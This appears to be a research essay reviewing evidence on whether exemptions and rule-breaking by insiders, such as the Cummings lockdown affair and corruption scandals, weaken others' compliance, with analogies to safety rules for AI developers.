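One exemption has ended all compliance. This is Granovetter's riot with six people, and the exempt developer is the one who breaks the window.

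If the thresholds are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 instead, exempting the first developer doesn't lead any others to stop complying, because the remaining five each see four others complying and none needs more than three. The rest also keep complying if the government exempts both developers with threshold 0. But if it also exempts the one with threshold 1, the remaining three stop complying too.

It also matters who gets the exemption. In the fragile group, exempting the developer with threshold 5 would not have changed whether any other developer complied, because none of the others needed all five of its rivals to comply. The damage comes from exempting the most committed developer, because the others' compliance depends on that developer's.

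A fall in legitimacy makes cascades more likely. If k is 10 for every developer, cutting felt duty by 2 raises each positive threshold by one. The sturdier group could lose its two most committed members because the other four had thresholds of 1, 2, 2 and 3. If those thresholds rise to 2, 3, 3 and 4, the same loss leads all four to stop complying.

A regulator looking at six compliant companies cannot tell which group it is dealing with. Granovetter warns that outcomes are a poor guide to what individuals want, so even if every company signed an agreement, the regulator cannot infer how many would stay if one left.

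Real groups are probably not so finely balanced. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in thresholds. In the model, compliance is also all or nothing, whereas a developer can cut its testing from three months to one. And if a rival stops testing in secret, the cascade may not start until other developers learn of it from a leak or infer it from a loss of market share.

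### If the exempt party does equivalent work

The examples so far assume that an exempt company skips the work. Suppose instead that the armed forces put the company's models through tests as demanding as the civilian ones. The company then bears the same cost and delay as its competitors, so it still counts as complying under the condition. In the fragile group, each of the other five developers still sees five others doing the work, so nobody stops.

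The developer in the first example would keep complying even if all five rivals were exempt on these terms and it resented the favouritism. Its sense of duty might fall from 5 to 3, but its reasons to comply would still total 6, more than the cost of 4.

Partial substitutes help too. If three rivals were exempt but bore half the usual burden, the competitive loss would be 3 instead of 6, and the total loss from complying would be 7, still below the original 8.

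If a company exempt from a safety rule had to pass equivalent classified tests instead, its competitors would be protected from losing business to it. But a competitor that cannot see the tests may assume that the company does nothing, and would then feel the same resentment and doubts as if that were true. Others therefore need to see enough of the equivalent duty to believe that it is real.

### Do people follow rule-breakers?

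Economists usually study reciprocity with public-goods games. Typically, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each token in the pot earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. Players who contribute only if others do are called conditional cooperators. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) cites earlier evidence of a "bad apple effect", in which a single defector can reduce cooperation in social dilemmas like this one.

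In these games, as in an industry, one player's selfishness costs the others money, so players may react out of both resentment and self-protection. Gächter and colleagues removed both motives with a task in which breaking the rule hurt nobody. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units, worth one dollar, and lost one unit every second. The stated rule was to wait for the green light, which took 12 seconds to appear, but there was no penalty for going through on red. Between 55% and 70% waited anyway, which cost them about half their earnings.

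In one version, 159 people said whether they would follow the rule if different shares of the other participants did. 20% would always follow it, 34% never would, and 31% would once enough others did. The remaining 15% fit none of these patterns. On average, 28.5% would comply if hardly anyone else did, and 56% if nearly everyone did.

Under Granovetter's formula, these answers imply that compliance would collapse only partially, because some people comply regardless of what others do. The share complying would fall from 100% to 56% and settle somewhere between 28.5% and 56%. A group of six has less protection because it could by chance contain nobody who complies unconditionally. If developers resembled these participants, which is doubtful, that would be true of about one group in four (0.8 to the power of 6 is 0.26).

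People may react to a real rule-breaker differently from how they say they would, so the researchers ran a larger experiment with 7,732 participants. Most participants saw one to six peers, shown as circles replaying the moves of earlier participants. Among those who saw no peers, 77% waited for the green light. In groups of two or more peers, a single rule-breaker reduced this share by about eight percentage points. When all six peers went through on red, 55% still waited. Seeing everyone obey hardly increased compliance.

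Nobody was competing, so lost business cannot explain the drop in compliance. It seems to be partly due to a changed norm. In a separate test, people who had seen the rule broken thought breaking it was less inappropriate, though they thought no worse of following it. Participants who had watched more violations also broke the rule more often when they next did the task alone, so the effect lasted a little. Contrary to the simple condition, people's sense of duty does depend on what others do, but for most people it does not disappear.

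The averages may overstate how often companies would comply, because a company's finance department routinely asks how much each choice would earn. Participants who had to answer such questions first were less likely to follow the rule, though at least 40% of them still waited when all six peers did not.

Penalties mattered only when they were likely. In another set of experiments, going through on red also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, and 61% of participants waited. Adding a 10% chance that rule-breakers would lose all their earnings left compliance almost unchanged, at 62%. A 90% chance raised it to 78%. If AI regulators detect few breaches, the expected penalty may do little to keep companies complying once others start breaking the rules.

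### What others do and what they approve of

An exemption may change what people do without changing what they think is right. Bicchieri, Fatas and colleagues (2021), in *In science we (should) trust*, varied behavior and belief separately in a survey of 11,558 people in nine countries in the spring of 2020. Respondents read about "somebody like you" in a country with COVID-19, where either most or few residents were staying at home, and either most or few believed people should. They then rated how likely this person was to stay at home, from 1 to 10.

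The average was 4.9 when few residents complied or approved, and 7.6 when most did both. It was 6.1 when most approved but few complied, and 5.8 when most complied but few approved. The combined effect of approval and behaviour was larger than the sum of their separate effects, so losing either one removed most of the increase. Results for keeping a distance from others were almost identical. In all nine countries the rating was higher when most residents did both than when few did either, and the difference ranged from about 30% in South Korea to about 85% in Spain. South Korea was the only country where the rating was not significantly lower when most people approved but few complied than when most did both.

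These were predictions about an imaginary person, and the gap between "most" and "few" is far larger than any a single exemption would cause. The economists Gabriella Conti and Pamela Giustinelli found that others' compliance changed British people's own compliance by only about two percentage points on average.

In the same survey, when most residents complied and approved, respondents who trusted scientists gave the imaginary person a 7.7 for staying at home, while those who did not gave 6.3. Trust in government made much less difference. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that people who doubt the danger are tempted to free-ride when everyone else is being careful. An exemption that led people to question the science could therefore do more harm than one that only lowered their opinion of the government, although the researchers only compared respondents who already differed in trust.

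### Does it matter who breaks the rule?

The traffic-light experiments involved anonymous strangers rather than insiders. Lindenberg, Six and Keizer (2021), in *Social contagion and goal framing*, argue that people read a violation as a sign of disrespect for rules in general, which makes them care less about acting properly. Graffiti on a wall made passers-by more likely to drop litter, and a sign prohibiting graffiti made the effect stronger. If this holds for AI companies, a visibly unenforced rule could weaken compliance with other rules. Lindenberg and colleagues recommend enforcing a rule or dropping it. They also argue that people will not treat a rule as binding if the authority that made it breaks it.

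People may become more compliant when the rule-breaker belongs to a group they do not want to resemble. In an experiment at Berlin's main railway station, people who passed ordinary Berliners smoking in a no-smoking area were more likely to smoke there themselves, while those who passed smokers with mohawks and black robes were less likely to. Similarly, an AI developer might make a show of its own care after a competitor it despises breaks a safety rule.

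Newer evidence casts doubt on how general this is. *Group identity and peer effects in rule‐following* (2025) reports an experiment in which 7,033 participants chose between two branches of a maze and had a strong incentive to take the forbidden one. Violations encouraged more violations, though most people still followed the rule, and it made no difference whether the rule-breaker belonged to the participant's own group. Seeing someone as an outsider is milder than despising them, so the Berlin result could still hold for rule-breakers whom people strongly dislike.

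None of these rule-breakers had authority, whereas d'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017) studied leaders. In *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, they set up small firms in a laboratory and chose the leaders at random. False reports increased a firm's earnings but harmed all the firms, much as careless testing might profit one AI developer at the expense of the industry. Leaders who had probably been dishonest in an earlier task were more likely to encourage dishonesty, and their firms misreported more. The effects were weaker when firms did not compete directly.

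The leaders influenced their followers through what they said to them and how they distributed money. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a dishonest manager can corrupt a safety team, but weaker evidence that people cheat because they have seen someone important do it.

Guerra (2022), in *How Leaders Influence (un)Ethical Behaviors Within Organizations*, comes closer to testing the effect of a leader's example. In a laboratory experiment, leaders and workers chose between automatic reporting of their results and self-reporting, which allowed cheating. Even workers who self-reported cheated less if their leader had chosen automatic reporting. But most leaders chose self-reporting, and they often punished workers who preferred the automatic system. An AI company's executives have the same kind of power over the staff who run its safety tests, whereas a minister or a rival's chief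 executive can influence those staff only indirectly.

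## What happened when a British government adviser broke the lockdown rules?

More was at stake in the Cummings affair than in a laboratory experiment on rule-breaking. Almost everyone in Britain heard about the affair, the lockdown rule was hard to follow, and breaking it could kill people. But researchers could not control who broke the rule, as they can in a laboratory. The government was also changing the rules in the same weeks, which makes it hard to tell how the affair itself affected compliance.

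The lockdown began on 23 March 2020. People with symptoms of COVID-19 had to stay at home for a week, and their households for two. On 27 March Cummings drove from London to Durham with his child and his wife, who was thought to have COVID-19. On 12 April, his wife's birthday, the family drove to the town of Barnard Castle, a 60-mile round trip. The Guardian and the Daily Mirror published the story on 22 May.

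Three days later Cummings defended himself at a televised press conference in the Downing Street garden. He argued that the guidelines allowed for exceptional circumstances, such as his need to protect his child. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, stood by him. On 28 May Durham Police announced that he might have broken the rules by driving to Barnard Castle, according to De Montfort University's *Fewer people following lockdown guidance since Dominic Cummings story broke*. Cummings did not apologise at the time and kept his job, although Scotland's chief medical officer had already lost hers for breaching the rules.

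### Confidence in the government

The clearest effect was on public confidence. *The Cummings effect*, by Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, used a weekly online survey run by University College London. From 24 April to 11 June, participants rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 (none at all) to 7 (complete). People in England rated the UK government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments.

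Confidence in the government had already dropped in England after 10 May, when Johnson announced that the lockdown would ease in stages. It then held steady, rising slightly, until 22 May, when it began to fall again. It fell fastest around 25 May, the day of the press conference, and had not recovered by 17 June. Fancourt and colleagues call the fall large but give no figure in the text of their letter. For a rough sense of scale, *Social norms, social identities and the COVID-19 pandemic* (Neville, Templeton and colleagues, 2021) cites other research in which trust in the government to give accurate information about the pandemic fell by 19% over six weeks.

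Scottish and Welsh people did not lose nearly as much confidence in their own governments. Participants also remained confident in the health service's ability to cope and in supplies of food and medicine. If people had just become gloomier about the pandemic, those ratings should have dropped too. This evidence and the timing make it very likely that the affair caused most of the fall.

It is less clear which part of the affair lowered confidence. Confidence fell fastest on the day Cummings defended the trip, not when the newspapers revealed it, so the defence may have done more damage than the journey. But Google searches for his name also peaked that day, and many people may only then have been learning about the trip. Robert Dingwall, a sociologist at Nottingham Trent University, thought "Cummings effect" might be too narrow a label. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer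 reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, he suggested that trust was already lower in England and that the trip may have been a last straw after earlier breaches by public figures.

The evidence on compliance is much weaker. Compliance with the guidelines was already falling before 22 May, and over the next three weeks the difference between England's decline and that of the other two nations grew. The Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper, cited the same UCL survey in reporting that the share of people following the guidelines completely had fallen from about 70% to just over 50%, but the affair cannot explain all of that fall.

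England had started easing its lockdown in mid-May, while the Scottish and Welsh governments kept their rules and message unchanged. The gap in compliance could therefore have widened even if Cummings had stayed in London. The researchers had a second comparison for confidence, using the health service, but they had none for compliance. The gap could also understate the trip's effect, because people in Scotland and Wales read about it too, and a comparison between the nations would not show a fall in compliance that all three shared.

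Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2021), in *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines*, used the survey to examine whether confidence affects compliance. They followed 51,600 adults from April to June and compared each person's answers over time. When people's confidence in the government rose above its usual level, they reported slightly better compliance in the next survey, usually a week later. Changes in compliance did not predict later changes in confidence, which counts against the idea that people break the rules first and then criticise the government to excuse themselves. Confidence in the health service, loneliness and knowledge of the virus did not predict later compliance.

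About a third of any change in compliance lasted until the next survey. If a lasting fall in confidence had the same small effect every week, the total effect would level off at about one and a half times the first week's (1 + 0.34 + 0.34² + ...). So the loss of confidence probably did reduce compliance, but only slightly.

The survey measured compliance with a single question about whether people were following the authorities' recommendations, which kept changing. Wright and colleagues think that this crude measure, along with people's wish to look good, probably makes the link seem weaker than it is. They also point out that a small change in compliance across a whole population can matter a great deal in an epidemic, especially if non-compliance spreads.

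### An experiment with a reminder

In *For Better or Worse?* (2025), Gabriella Conti and Pamela Giustinelli report a randomised experiment on the affair. They surveyed about 1,100 adults in early May 2020, before the story broke, and surveyed them again on 28 May on the pretext of asking about the new contact-tracing service. A random half read a timeline of the affair, from the lockdown announcement to the press conference, before answering the questions, and the other half read it afterwards.

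Participants estimated how likely they were, over the next four weeks, to never leave home, comply strictly, comply with discretion (occasionally breaking the rules), or ignore the rules altogether. The four chances had to add up to 100%. The table shows the average answers without the reminder and how many percentage points the reminder added or removed.

| Planned conduct | Labour supporters, no reminder | Effect of reminder | Conservative supporters, no reminder | Effect of reminder |
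|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave home | 18.7% | −7.7 | 11.4% | +2.6 |
| Strict compliance | 57.8% | −0.1 | 62.5% | −0.8 |
| Discretionary compliance | 17.3% | +7.4 | 19.9% | −2.8 |
| Non-compliance | 6.3% | +0.3 | 6.2% | +0.9 |

Only the two effects of more than seven points, both among supporters of the opposition Labour party, were statistically significant. Labour supporters' stated chance of breaking the rules at least occasionally, which is the sum of the last two rows, rose from about 24% to 31%. They planned to bend the rules more often, but hardly any more of them planned to abandon the rules.

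Some of the change was not a loss of compliance, because only people who were self-isolating or medically vulnerable were supposed to stay indoors the whole time. Everyone else could go out for a few reasons, such as shopping and exercise. A healthy person who stopped staying at home all the time might still have followed every rule. The averages also don't show how individuals changed. Some people may have gone from staying at home to strict compliance while a similar number went from strict compliance to bending the rules.

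Conti and Giustinelli also compared each person's answers in the two surveys and found another effect that did not depend on party. People who had expected in early May to bend the rules were more likely to stick to that plan if they had read the reminder. The researchers estimated that someone who had put their chance of bending the rules at 50% would answer about eight points higher with the reminder than without it, while someone who had put it at zero would barely change. An official's breach may therefore mainly give an excuse to people who were already inclined to bend the rules.

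In the experiment, 96% of participants already knew about the affair, and 82% thought Cummings had broken the rules. The experiment therefore measured the effect of being reminded of the affair rather than learning about it. People who had not yet read the timeline may already have relaxed their compliance because of the news, in which case the affair's full effect was larger than the table shows. But a reminder seconds before a question probably affects the answer more than it affects behaviour three weeks later.

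### Neighbours and officials

In the first survey, Conti and Giustinelli had also asked participants how likely they would be to follow the rules if 75% of people in their area complied, and if 25% did. Participants' own chance of complying differed by an average of just two points between the two scenarios.

The average effect is small partly because people reacted in opposite ways. When their neighbours were careless, participants were 2.9 points less likely to comply strictly but about one point more likely never to leave home, evidently because some were inclined to copy their neighbours and others to avoid them. Medically vulnerable people became 0.7 points more likely to comply overall, but there were only 115 of them, too few to distinguish this from no change. People with no experience of COVID-19, either personally or through someone close to them, became about 2.6 points less likely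 to comply.

Reading about Cummings's trip changed Labour supporters' plans almost four times as much as imagining that most of their neighbours had stopped complying. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one comes from a real event and the other from a hypothetical question. But if people had treated Cummings as just one more person breaking the rules, his trip should have made almost no difference. Conti and Giustinelli think it mattered because it damaged trust in the government.

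Watching the prime minister defend his adviser might also have made people less ashamed of being caught doing the same. That could matter because, in Conti and Giustinelli's model of people's choices, the psychological distress of being caught was among the strongest deterrents, along with the fear of dying, whereas the size of the expected fine made no detectable difference. They did not test whether the defence reduced people's shame, but if it did, a government can weaken deterrence without changing any penalty.

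### Could anger make people more careful?

The psychologist Stephen Reicher suggested that Cummings might become an anti-role model, a rule-breaker whose conduct angers people into following the rule more closely. The main evidence for this comes from *Public compliance and COVID-19* (Jackson, Bradford and colleagues, 2020), which describes a panel of just over 1,000 people in ten English, Scottish and Welsh cities. The researchers surveyed the panel for the third time on 2–4 June, less than two weeks after the story broke.

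Nearly everyone had heard about the trip. Of those who had, 84% thought it unjustified and 68% were angry about it. Most participants (84%) agreed that people in power bend the rules when they need to, and 61% agreed that people in their own community do, but only 16% thought it was all right to do so themselves.

That last attitude is rule cynicism, the belief that rules are not really binding and may be bent when convenient. People who held it kept their distance from others less and were less willing to cooperate with contact tracers. Rule cynicism predicted both at least as strongly as fear of the virus, social norms or belief in the legitimacy of the law did. Cynics were also much more likely to think that people in power bend the rules. But Jackson and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the other factors, people who were angry with Cummings were more likely to follow the distancing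 guidelines and less likely to think that bending the rules was acceptable.

They called these findings provisional, and the survey's wording is another reason for caution. Respondents reported how often they had kept their distance "since the authorities took measures", a period of more than two months that was mostly over when the story broke. Anger in late May cannot have caused anyone to keep their distance in April. It is at least as likely that people who had sacrificed most were angriest with someone who had not.

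The link between cynicism and conduct has a similar problem. Someone who visited friends all spring has a motive to believe that bending the rules is acceptable, and agreeing with that statement comes close to admitting the visits. The questions about contact tracing avoid the timing problem because they were about the future, but they measured willingness rather than conduct.

Neville and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect an anti-role model. They argue that people learn how to behave from groups they feel part of. If people see a rule-breaker as one of their own, breaking the rule seems normal. If they see him as an outsider, his conduct shows them what "we" don't do. But their evidence that this happened with Cummings is the ten-city panel, so it does not add independent support.

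The reminder experiment is a better test of the theory. The reminder made Labour supporters more willing to bend the rules, while Conservatives did not change significantly. The theory predicts that Labour supporters would become more careful, because they had more reason than Conservatives to see Cummings, who worked for a Conservative prime minister, as an outsider. However, party allegiance is a rough guide to anger, and an angry minority may have reacted differently. A Labour supporter could also dislike the government and still regard it as the authority that had asked for a shared sacrifice.

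YouGov's *One in five have started breaking lockdown rules more* also gives little sign of a large anti-role-model effect. In this poll, 21% said they were following the rules less strictly than before, and only 2% more strictly. People who already followed every rule could not become stricter, and anger may have kept some of them from becoming less strict. But if the affair made people more careful, few of them noticed.

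### Did people break the rules more often?

YouGov asked the 21% why they had become less strict. About a third, or roughly 7% of the public, mentioned Cummings. Some of them may have used him as an excuse for something they would have done anyway. People also had other reasons to relax. The share who thought the situation was getting better had risen from 58% to 76% in two weeks.

Many people had also broken the rules before they knew about the trip. *Public attitudes on compliance with COVID-19 lockdown restrictions* (Halliday, Meers and Tomlinson, 2020) reported on 8 May that about 32% of respondents had bent or broken at least one restriction in the previous week. Finding out whether the affair increased rule-breaking requires comparing people's behaviour before and after 22 May.

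Researchers at De Montfort University came close to such a comparison. They surveyed about 1,000 people on 19 May, three days before the story broke, and another 200 on 27 May. The share who admitted breaking the rules because they disagreed with them rose from 4.2% to 9%, according to The Conversation's *We asked people if they were breaking lockdown rules*. That 9% is only about 18 people, so the true increase could plausibly be from less than one percentage point to about nine.

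The researchers acknowledged that people might have been breaking the rules more, or might only have become more willing to admit it. Someone who drove to see her parents in April might have kept quiet about it until a senior official defended a longer journey. She might also have changed her explanation. Respondents could attribute a breach to personal need, helping someone else or disagreement with the rules, and disagreement may have become a more respectable reason after 22 May. The researchers thought that greater willingness to admit breaches was itself dangerous because it could weaken the norm for everyone else. That is plausible, but it would be a later effect, which their survey did not measure.

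Another poll covered people with symptoms, whose compliance mattered most. Left Foot Forward's *Did people stop following the rules because of Cummings?* (2020) used weekly figures from the polling company BMG. The share of people with symptoms who said they were isolating peaked on 18–20 May and was lower on 25–27 May. But a weekly figure often falls by chance the week after a peak. Left Foot Forward is also a left-wing site with an interest in the conclusion.

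People's own accounts show how the affair could have affected behaviour. One respondent quoted in *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19* complained that those who had obeyed were "not considered the same as those with influence", which is the loss of standing that Lind and Tyler's theory predicts. In a focus group described in *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, a participant said that when people don't respect the government, "everybody makes up their own rules". Another person, quoted in The Conversation's *People have been switching off from coronavirus news*, blamed a crowded beach on the Cummings revelations "mixed with the hot weather".

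### What the phones recorded

Phone data don't depend on what people will admit. *Has there been a “Cummings effect” on lockdown compliance?* (Calcea, 2020), a New Statesman article, found that travel in the UK rose sharply in the week of the press conference. But it had already been rising. Requests for driving directions on Apple Maps rose from about 55% of their pre-pandemic level on 13 May to 72% on 22 May, the day the Cummings story appeared. Requests for walking directions rose from 51% to 65% over the same period.

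Google's figures show a larger rise in visits to parks, from 106% of the normal level on 13 May to 236% on 25 May. But 25 May was a bank holiday, and some of the hottest days of the year fell around it. Google also based its "normal" level on January and early February, when few people sit in parks. Visits to shops, stations and workplaces rose only slightly.

The rise in travel began well before May. Imperial College London's *Mobile data shows high compliance with lockdown rules across the UK* (2020) reported that movement outside the home fell to 15% of normal on the first weekend of the lockdown, then rose slowly but steadily. *Not going out during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Shuttleworth, 2023) analysed Google data over a longer period and found no consistent differences between the UK's nations in how much time people spent at home, although stricter lockdowns and public holidays had clear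 effects. This analysis could have missed a brief English reaction to Cummings, but a large and lasting one should have shown up as a difference between England and the other nations.

Travel is also a poor measure of compliance. From 13 May people in England could exercise outdoors as often as they liked, so someone who walked to the park twice a day was moving more without breaking the rules. On 28 May Johnson announced that groups of up to six could meet outside from 1 June, which makes movement after that date even harder to interpret. To isolate the effect of the affair, researchers would need to count something that remained illegal throughout, such as overnight stays in other people's homes, and compare areas where people reacted differently to the affair.

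### Other reasons for the decline

*Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2020) discusses several reasons why compliance declined between May and July. In May the government replaced its slogan "stay at home" with "stay alert", which describes a state of mind rather than an action. It repeatedly announced changes to the rules, and surveys showed that people knew the rules less well and felt less at risk. The sense that everyone was in it together was also fading, partly because the pandemic was harming some groups much more than others.

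Drury and colleagues think the Cummings affair acted alongside these causes. In their view, it helped to destroy the sense of unity by suggesting that the privileged had separate rules, and this made the vaguer messages less effective. If so, the affair's effect depended on its timing, because "stay alert" invites people to use their judgment, as Cummings said he had, while a clear order to stay at home leaves little room for interpretation.

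Jackson and colleagues found that belief in the legitimacy of the law did not predict compliance with the strict lockdown of April and mid-May, but did predict social distancing in early June, when participants were less sure what the rules were. The change may only reflect the different conduct they measured, but it could mean that an elite violation does more harm to a vague rule than to a precise one. Many AI safety rules are vague and leave developers to decide how thoroughly to test.

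### Low trust without a collapse in compliance

The official inquiry into the pandemic reached a firmer conclusion than most researchers. It said in its second report that rule-breaking by politicians and advisers had undermined public confidence and significantly increased the risk of people not following the rules, the BBC reported on 20 November 2025. Cummings rejected the report as a rewriting of history. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, also said the public is entitled to expect rule-makers to obey their own rules, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, and that principle is sound whether or not anyone else's behaviour changed.

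The UK Covid-19 Inquiry words this more carefully in its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, which says the allegations of rule-breaking "caused huge distress and undermined public confidence". The summary mentions damage to compliance elsewhere, as a result of confusion between official advice and binding law.

In the months after the affair, public confidence in the government diverged widely from public behaviour. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19 in the UK and Spain*, a research review, cites evidence that confidence in the British government's handling of the pandemic fell in May 2020 and did not recover until the vaccination programme. Surveys in *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* found that in autumn 2020 most people in England had little or no trust in the government to control the spread of the virus.

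England went into its second lockdown that November. Ed Manley and colleagues used phone data from more than a million people to track how often members of different households mixed, which is a more direct measure of rule-breaking than driving or walking. Medical Xpress' *COVID-19* (2021) reported that compliance was weaker than in the first lockdown but that mixing remained relatively low. The affair may have contributed to the weakening, as may eight months of restrictions. Most people still stayed apart even though most distrusted the government, which suggests that compliance did not depend heavily on trust.

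During the third lockdown, in early 2021, trust in the government rose significantly as the vaccination programme got going, but compliance fell, with more household mixing by mid-February. The vaccines probably explain both changes, because they made the government look competent and meeting other people seem less dangerous. Likewise, a poll showing that staff at AI developers had lost or regained trust in a regulator would be weak evidence of how carefully they were testing their models.

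## Do other political scandals change how the public behaves?

Most of the evidence on Cummings came from surveys. Economists have studied scandals in Italy, Mexico and Brazil using records of what people did, including supermarket audits, exam papers and phone locations. Their results suggest that a leader's misconduct can affect behaviour, even towards rules unrelated to the leader. Studies of other scandals mostly measured trust, which sometimes fell, sometimes stayed the same and in one case rose.

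### Supermarket theft and exam cheating

Gulino and Masera (2023), in *Contagious Dishonesty*, tested whether people steal more from supermarkets after news of corruption among local officials. They used data from nearly 300,000 checkouts in the northern Italian provinces of Modena and Ferrara, where customers scanned their own groceries and staff checked a random selection of them for unscanned items.

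The American Economic Association's *Scandals and moral breakdown* (2023) found that shoppers in affected towns were at least 16% more likely to steal in the days after a scandal broke. If 50 shoppers in every 1,000 normally stole something, for example, at least 58 would do so after a scandal. Before the scandal, shoppers in these towns were no more likely to steal than shoppers elsewhere, and theft returned to normal after four days.

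Gulino and Masera have suggestive evidence that people felt less guilty about stealing after a scandal, which may explain the increase. Reduced fear of punishment cannot explain it, because the material incentives had not changed. Nor were the shoppers taking revenge on the officials, since the supermarket bore the loss.

In *The Power of Example*, Ajzenman (2021) found a similar effect in Mexican schools. Auditors check how municipalities spend federal money, and they published their reports two years after any corruption took place. Ajzenman combined the reports with results from a compulsory national exam, in which software had searched for pairs of pupils in the same classroom whose wrong answers were suspiciously alike. After a report exposed local corruption, secondary pupils in that municipality were 10% more likely to cheat.

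The two-year delay separates the effect of having a corrupt local government from the effect of finding out about it. Cheating rose only after publication. Schools did not punish cheating, so again the rise cannot be explained by pupils becoming less afraid of punishment. Cheating did not change in the primary school exams, which adults also supervised, and this suggests that the rise did not come from less strict supervision. Ajzenman thinks the younger children knew too little about politics to react.

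In a separate survey, adults interviewed after a report came out expressed 30% more "uncivic" values than similar adults interviewed before it, and were more likely to think that success requires cheating.

In both countries, people's sense of duty seems to have weakened while the expected penalty stayed the same. The change also spread from one kind of rule to another, as one would expect from Lindenberg and colleagues' argument about disrespect for rules in general.

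Rivera, Seira and Jha (2026), in *Apex Corruption Erodes Democratic Values*, tested the effect of scandals with an experiment. They recruited more than 3,300 people in Oaxaca, Mexico, shortly before the 2021 elections and showed a randomly chosen group three minutes of real footage of senior politicians exchanging stacks of cash. In a game where participants could steal without consequences, those who had seen the footage took 4.3% more of the money meant for public projects in their municipality. They also took slightly more from an anonymous neighbour, though the evidence for this was weaker.

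However, another group watched a video about Mexico's poor economic performance that contained no evidence of corruption, and they also became more inclined to steal. Some of the dishonesty may therefore have come from general discontent with the state of the country. Voter turnout differed between the groups, falling by 4 to 6 percentage points among people who saw the corruption footage and rising by 8 to 10 points among those who saw the economic video.

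### When a president says the rule is unnecessary

In March 2020, Brazil's state governments were introducing social distancing while the president, Jair Bolsonaro, played down the virus. Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023), in *More than Words*, studied what happened after two events, on 15 and 24 March, at which he publicly challenged the distancing policies. They used location data from about 60 million phones to calculate the share that stayed within 450 metres of home each day. They compared municipalities where most voters had backed Bolsonaro in 2018 with the rest.

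Social distancing fell in the pro-Bolsonaro municipalities relative to the others, and the difference lasted at least a week. Credit card spending rose immediately, which suggests that people were going out to shop. The effects were concentrated in places with more media access, more active Twitter accounts and more evangelical Christians, an important group of Bolsonaro's voters.

Bolsonaro appeared among crowds against his own health minister's advice, but unlike an ordinary elite violator, he also told Brazilians that the illness was no worse than a mild flu. Supporters who believed him had a reason to go out even if they felt no resentment and respected rules as much as before. Cummings, by contrast, never argued that the lockdown was pointless. The Brazilian study is therefore good evidence that leaders can change what people believe about a danger, but weaker evidence that leaders'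 hypocrisy makes the public less compliant.

The comparison also measures a gap between two kinds of places, so part of that gap could have come from Bolsonaro's opponents staying home more, as the anti-role-model theory predicts.

### Why some effects last longer

| Study | What changed | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Gulino and Masera, Italy | Supermarket theft | Four days |
| Ajzenman and colleagues, Brazil | Staying near home | At least a week |
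| Rivera and colleagues, Mexico | Support for democracy | At least four months |
| Ajzenman, Mexico | Cheating in exams | More than a year |

These differences partly reflect how often the researchers could observe people. Supermarkets audit shoppers all the time, so Gulino and Masera could see theft rise and fall within a week. Mexican pupils took the exam once a year, so a four-day burst of cheating would rarely have coincided with it, and the results could reveal only longer-lasting changes. In Brazil, the second event came nine days after the first, so it is hard to tell how long either effect would have lasted alone.

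The scandals may also have affected people in different ways. If Italian shoppers were reacting in anger or disgust, the feeling could easily have passed within days. Mexican teenagers may have learned a more lasting lesson about how people get ahead, which would fit the change in adults' values. The effect in schools eventually faded, but Ajzenman expected this because each year younger pupils, who had been less exposed to the scandal, replaced the oldest ones. The pupils who left may have kept their new attitude.

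Rivera and colleagues found that support for democracy seemed to fall further among people who saw evidence of a second scandal. They tested this for attitudes, so it remains uncertain whether repeated scandals also affect behavior more than a single one does.

### Partygate and the expenses scandal

In early 2022 British newspapers widely reported that Boris Johnson and his staff had held parties in Downing Street during the lockdowns. *Political Scandals and Vertical Contagion in Multilevel Systems* (Larner, Johns and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on this scandal, known as Partygate, with 1,250 people in Scotland. A randomly chosen group read a short reminder of the accusations before all the participants rated how far they trusted various politicians and officials to behave ethically.

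The reminder reduced trust in UK ministers and civil servants and, less certainly, in members of the UK parliament. But it increased trust in Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish parliament by about as much. Larner and colleagues call this a contrast effect. The Scottish National Party governed Scotland and the Conservatives governed the UK, so Scots could see the two governments as rivals and think better of one when the other was involved in a scandal. In a second experiment, about an investigation into the Scottish National Party's finances, trust in Scottish civil servants fell, but trust in UK politicians did not rise.

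Comparing England with Scotland after Cummings's trip could overstate how much compliance fell in England. The trip may have made Scots trust their own government more by contrast, and comply more as a result, which would have widened the gap between the two nations.

A scandal about one politician may not damage trust in politicians generally. In 2009 the Daily Telegraph revealed how members of parliament (MPs) claimed expenses, and 90% of respondents to a later survey said the claims made them very angry. Some of the claims that caused the most anger were technically within the rules, such as those from MPs who switched which home counted as their second. So people can resent privileges that the rules allow, and they might resent an insider exemption too.

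Kelly and Tilley (2025), in *Misconduct by Voters' Own Representatives Does Not Affect Voters' Generalized Political Trust*, examined the answers of 16,429 people in 608 constituencies. Voters tended to know if their own MP was implicated in misconduct, and approved less of MPs who were. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval was 0.10 lower for the most heavily implicated MP than for the least. But voters with a heavily implicated MP trusted parliament and politicians as much as other voters did, and were just as satisfied with democracy.

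This is a strong null result for the effect of one's own MP. It cannot show how much the scandal as a whole damaged trust, because people in every constituency had read about it. Trust fell nationally, but the drop was not especially large, and trust had been declining for a long time.

Scandals may do more damage when they involve more important politicians. Rivera and colleagues also compared people in 17 Latin American countries who answered surveys just before a scandal with those who answered just after. Scandals involving top politicians reduced support for democracy and trust in its institutions, while those involving lower-level officials had little or no effect. But local scandals increased theft in Italy and cheating in Mexico, so minor scandals may affect people's behaviour even if they don't change people's opinion of democracy.

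### A Dutch wedding and vaccines for insiders

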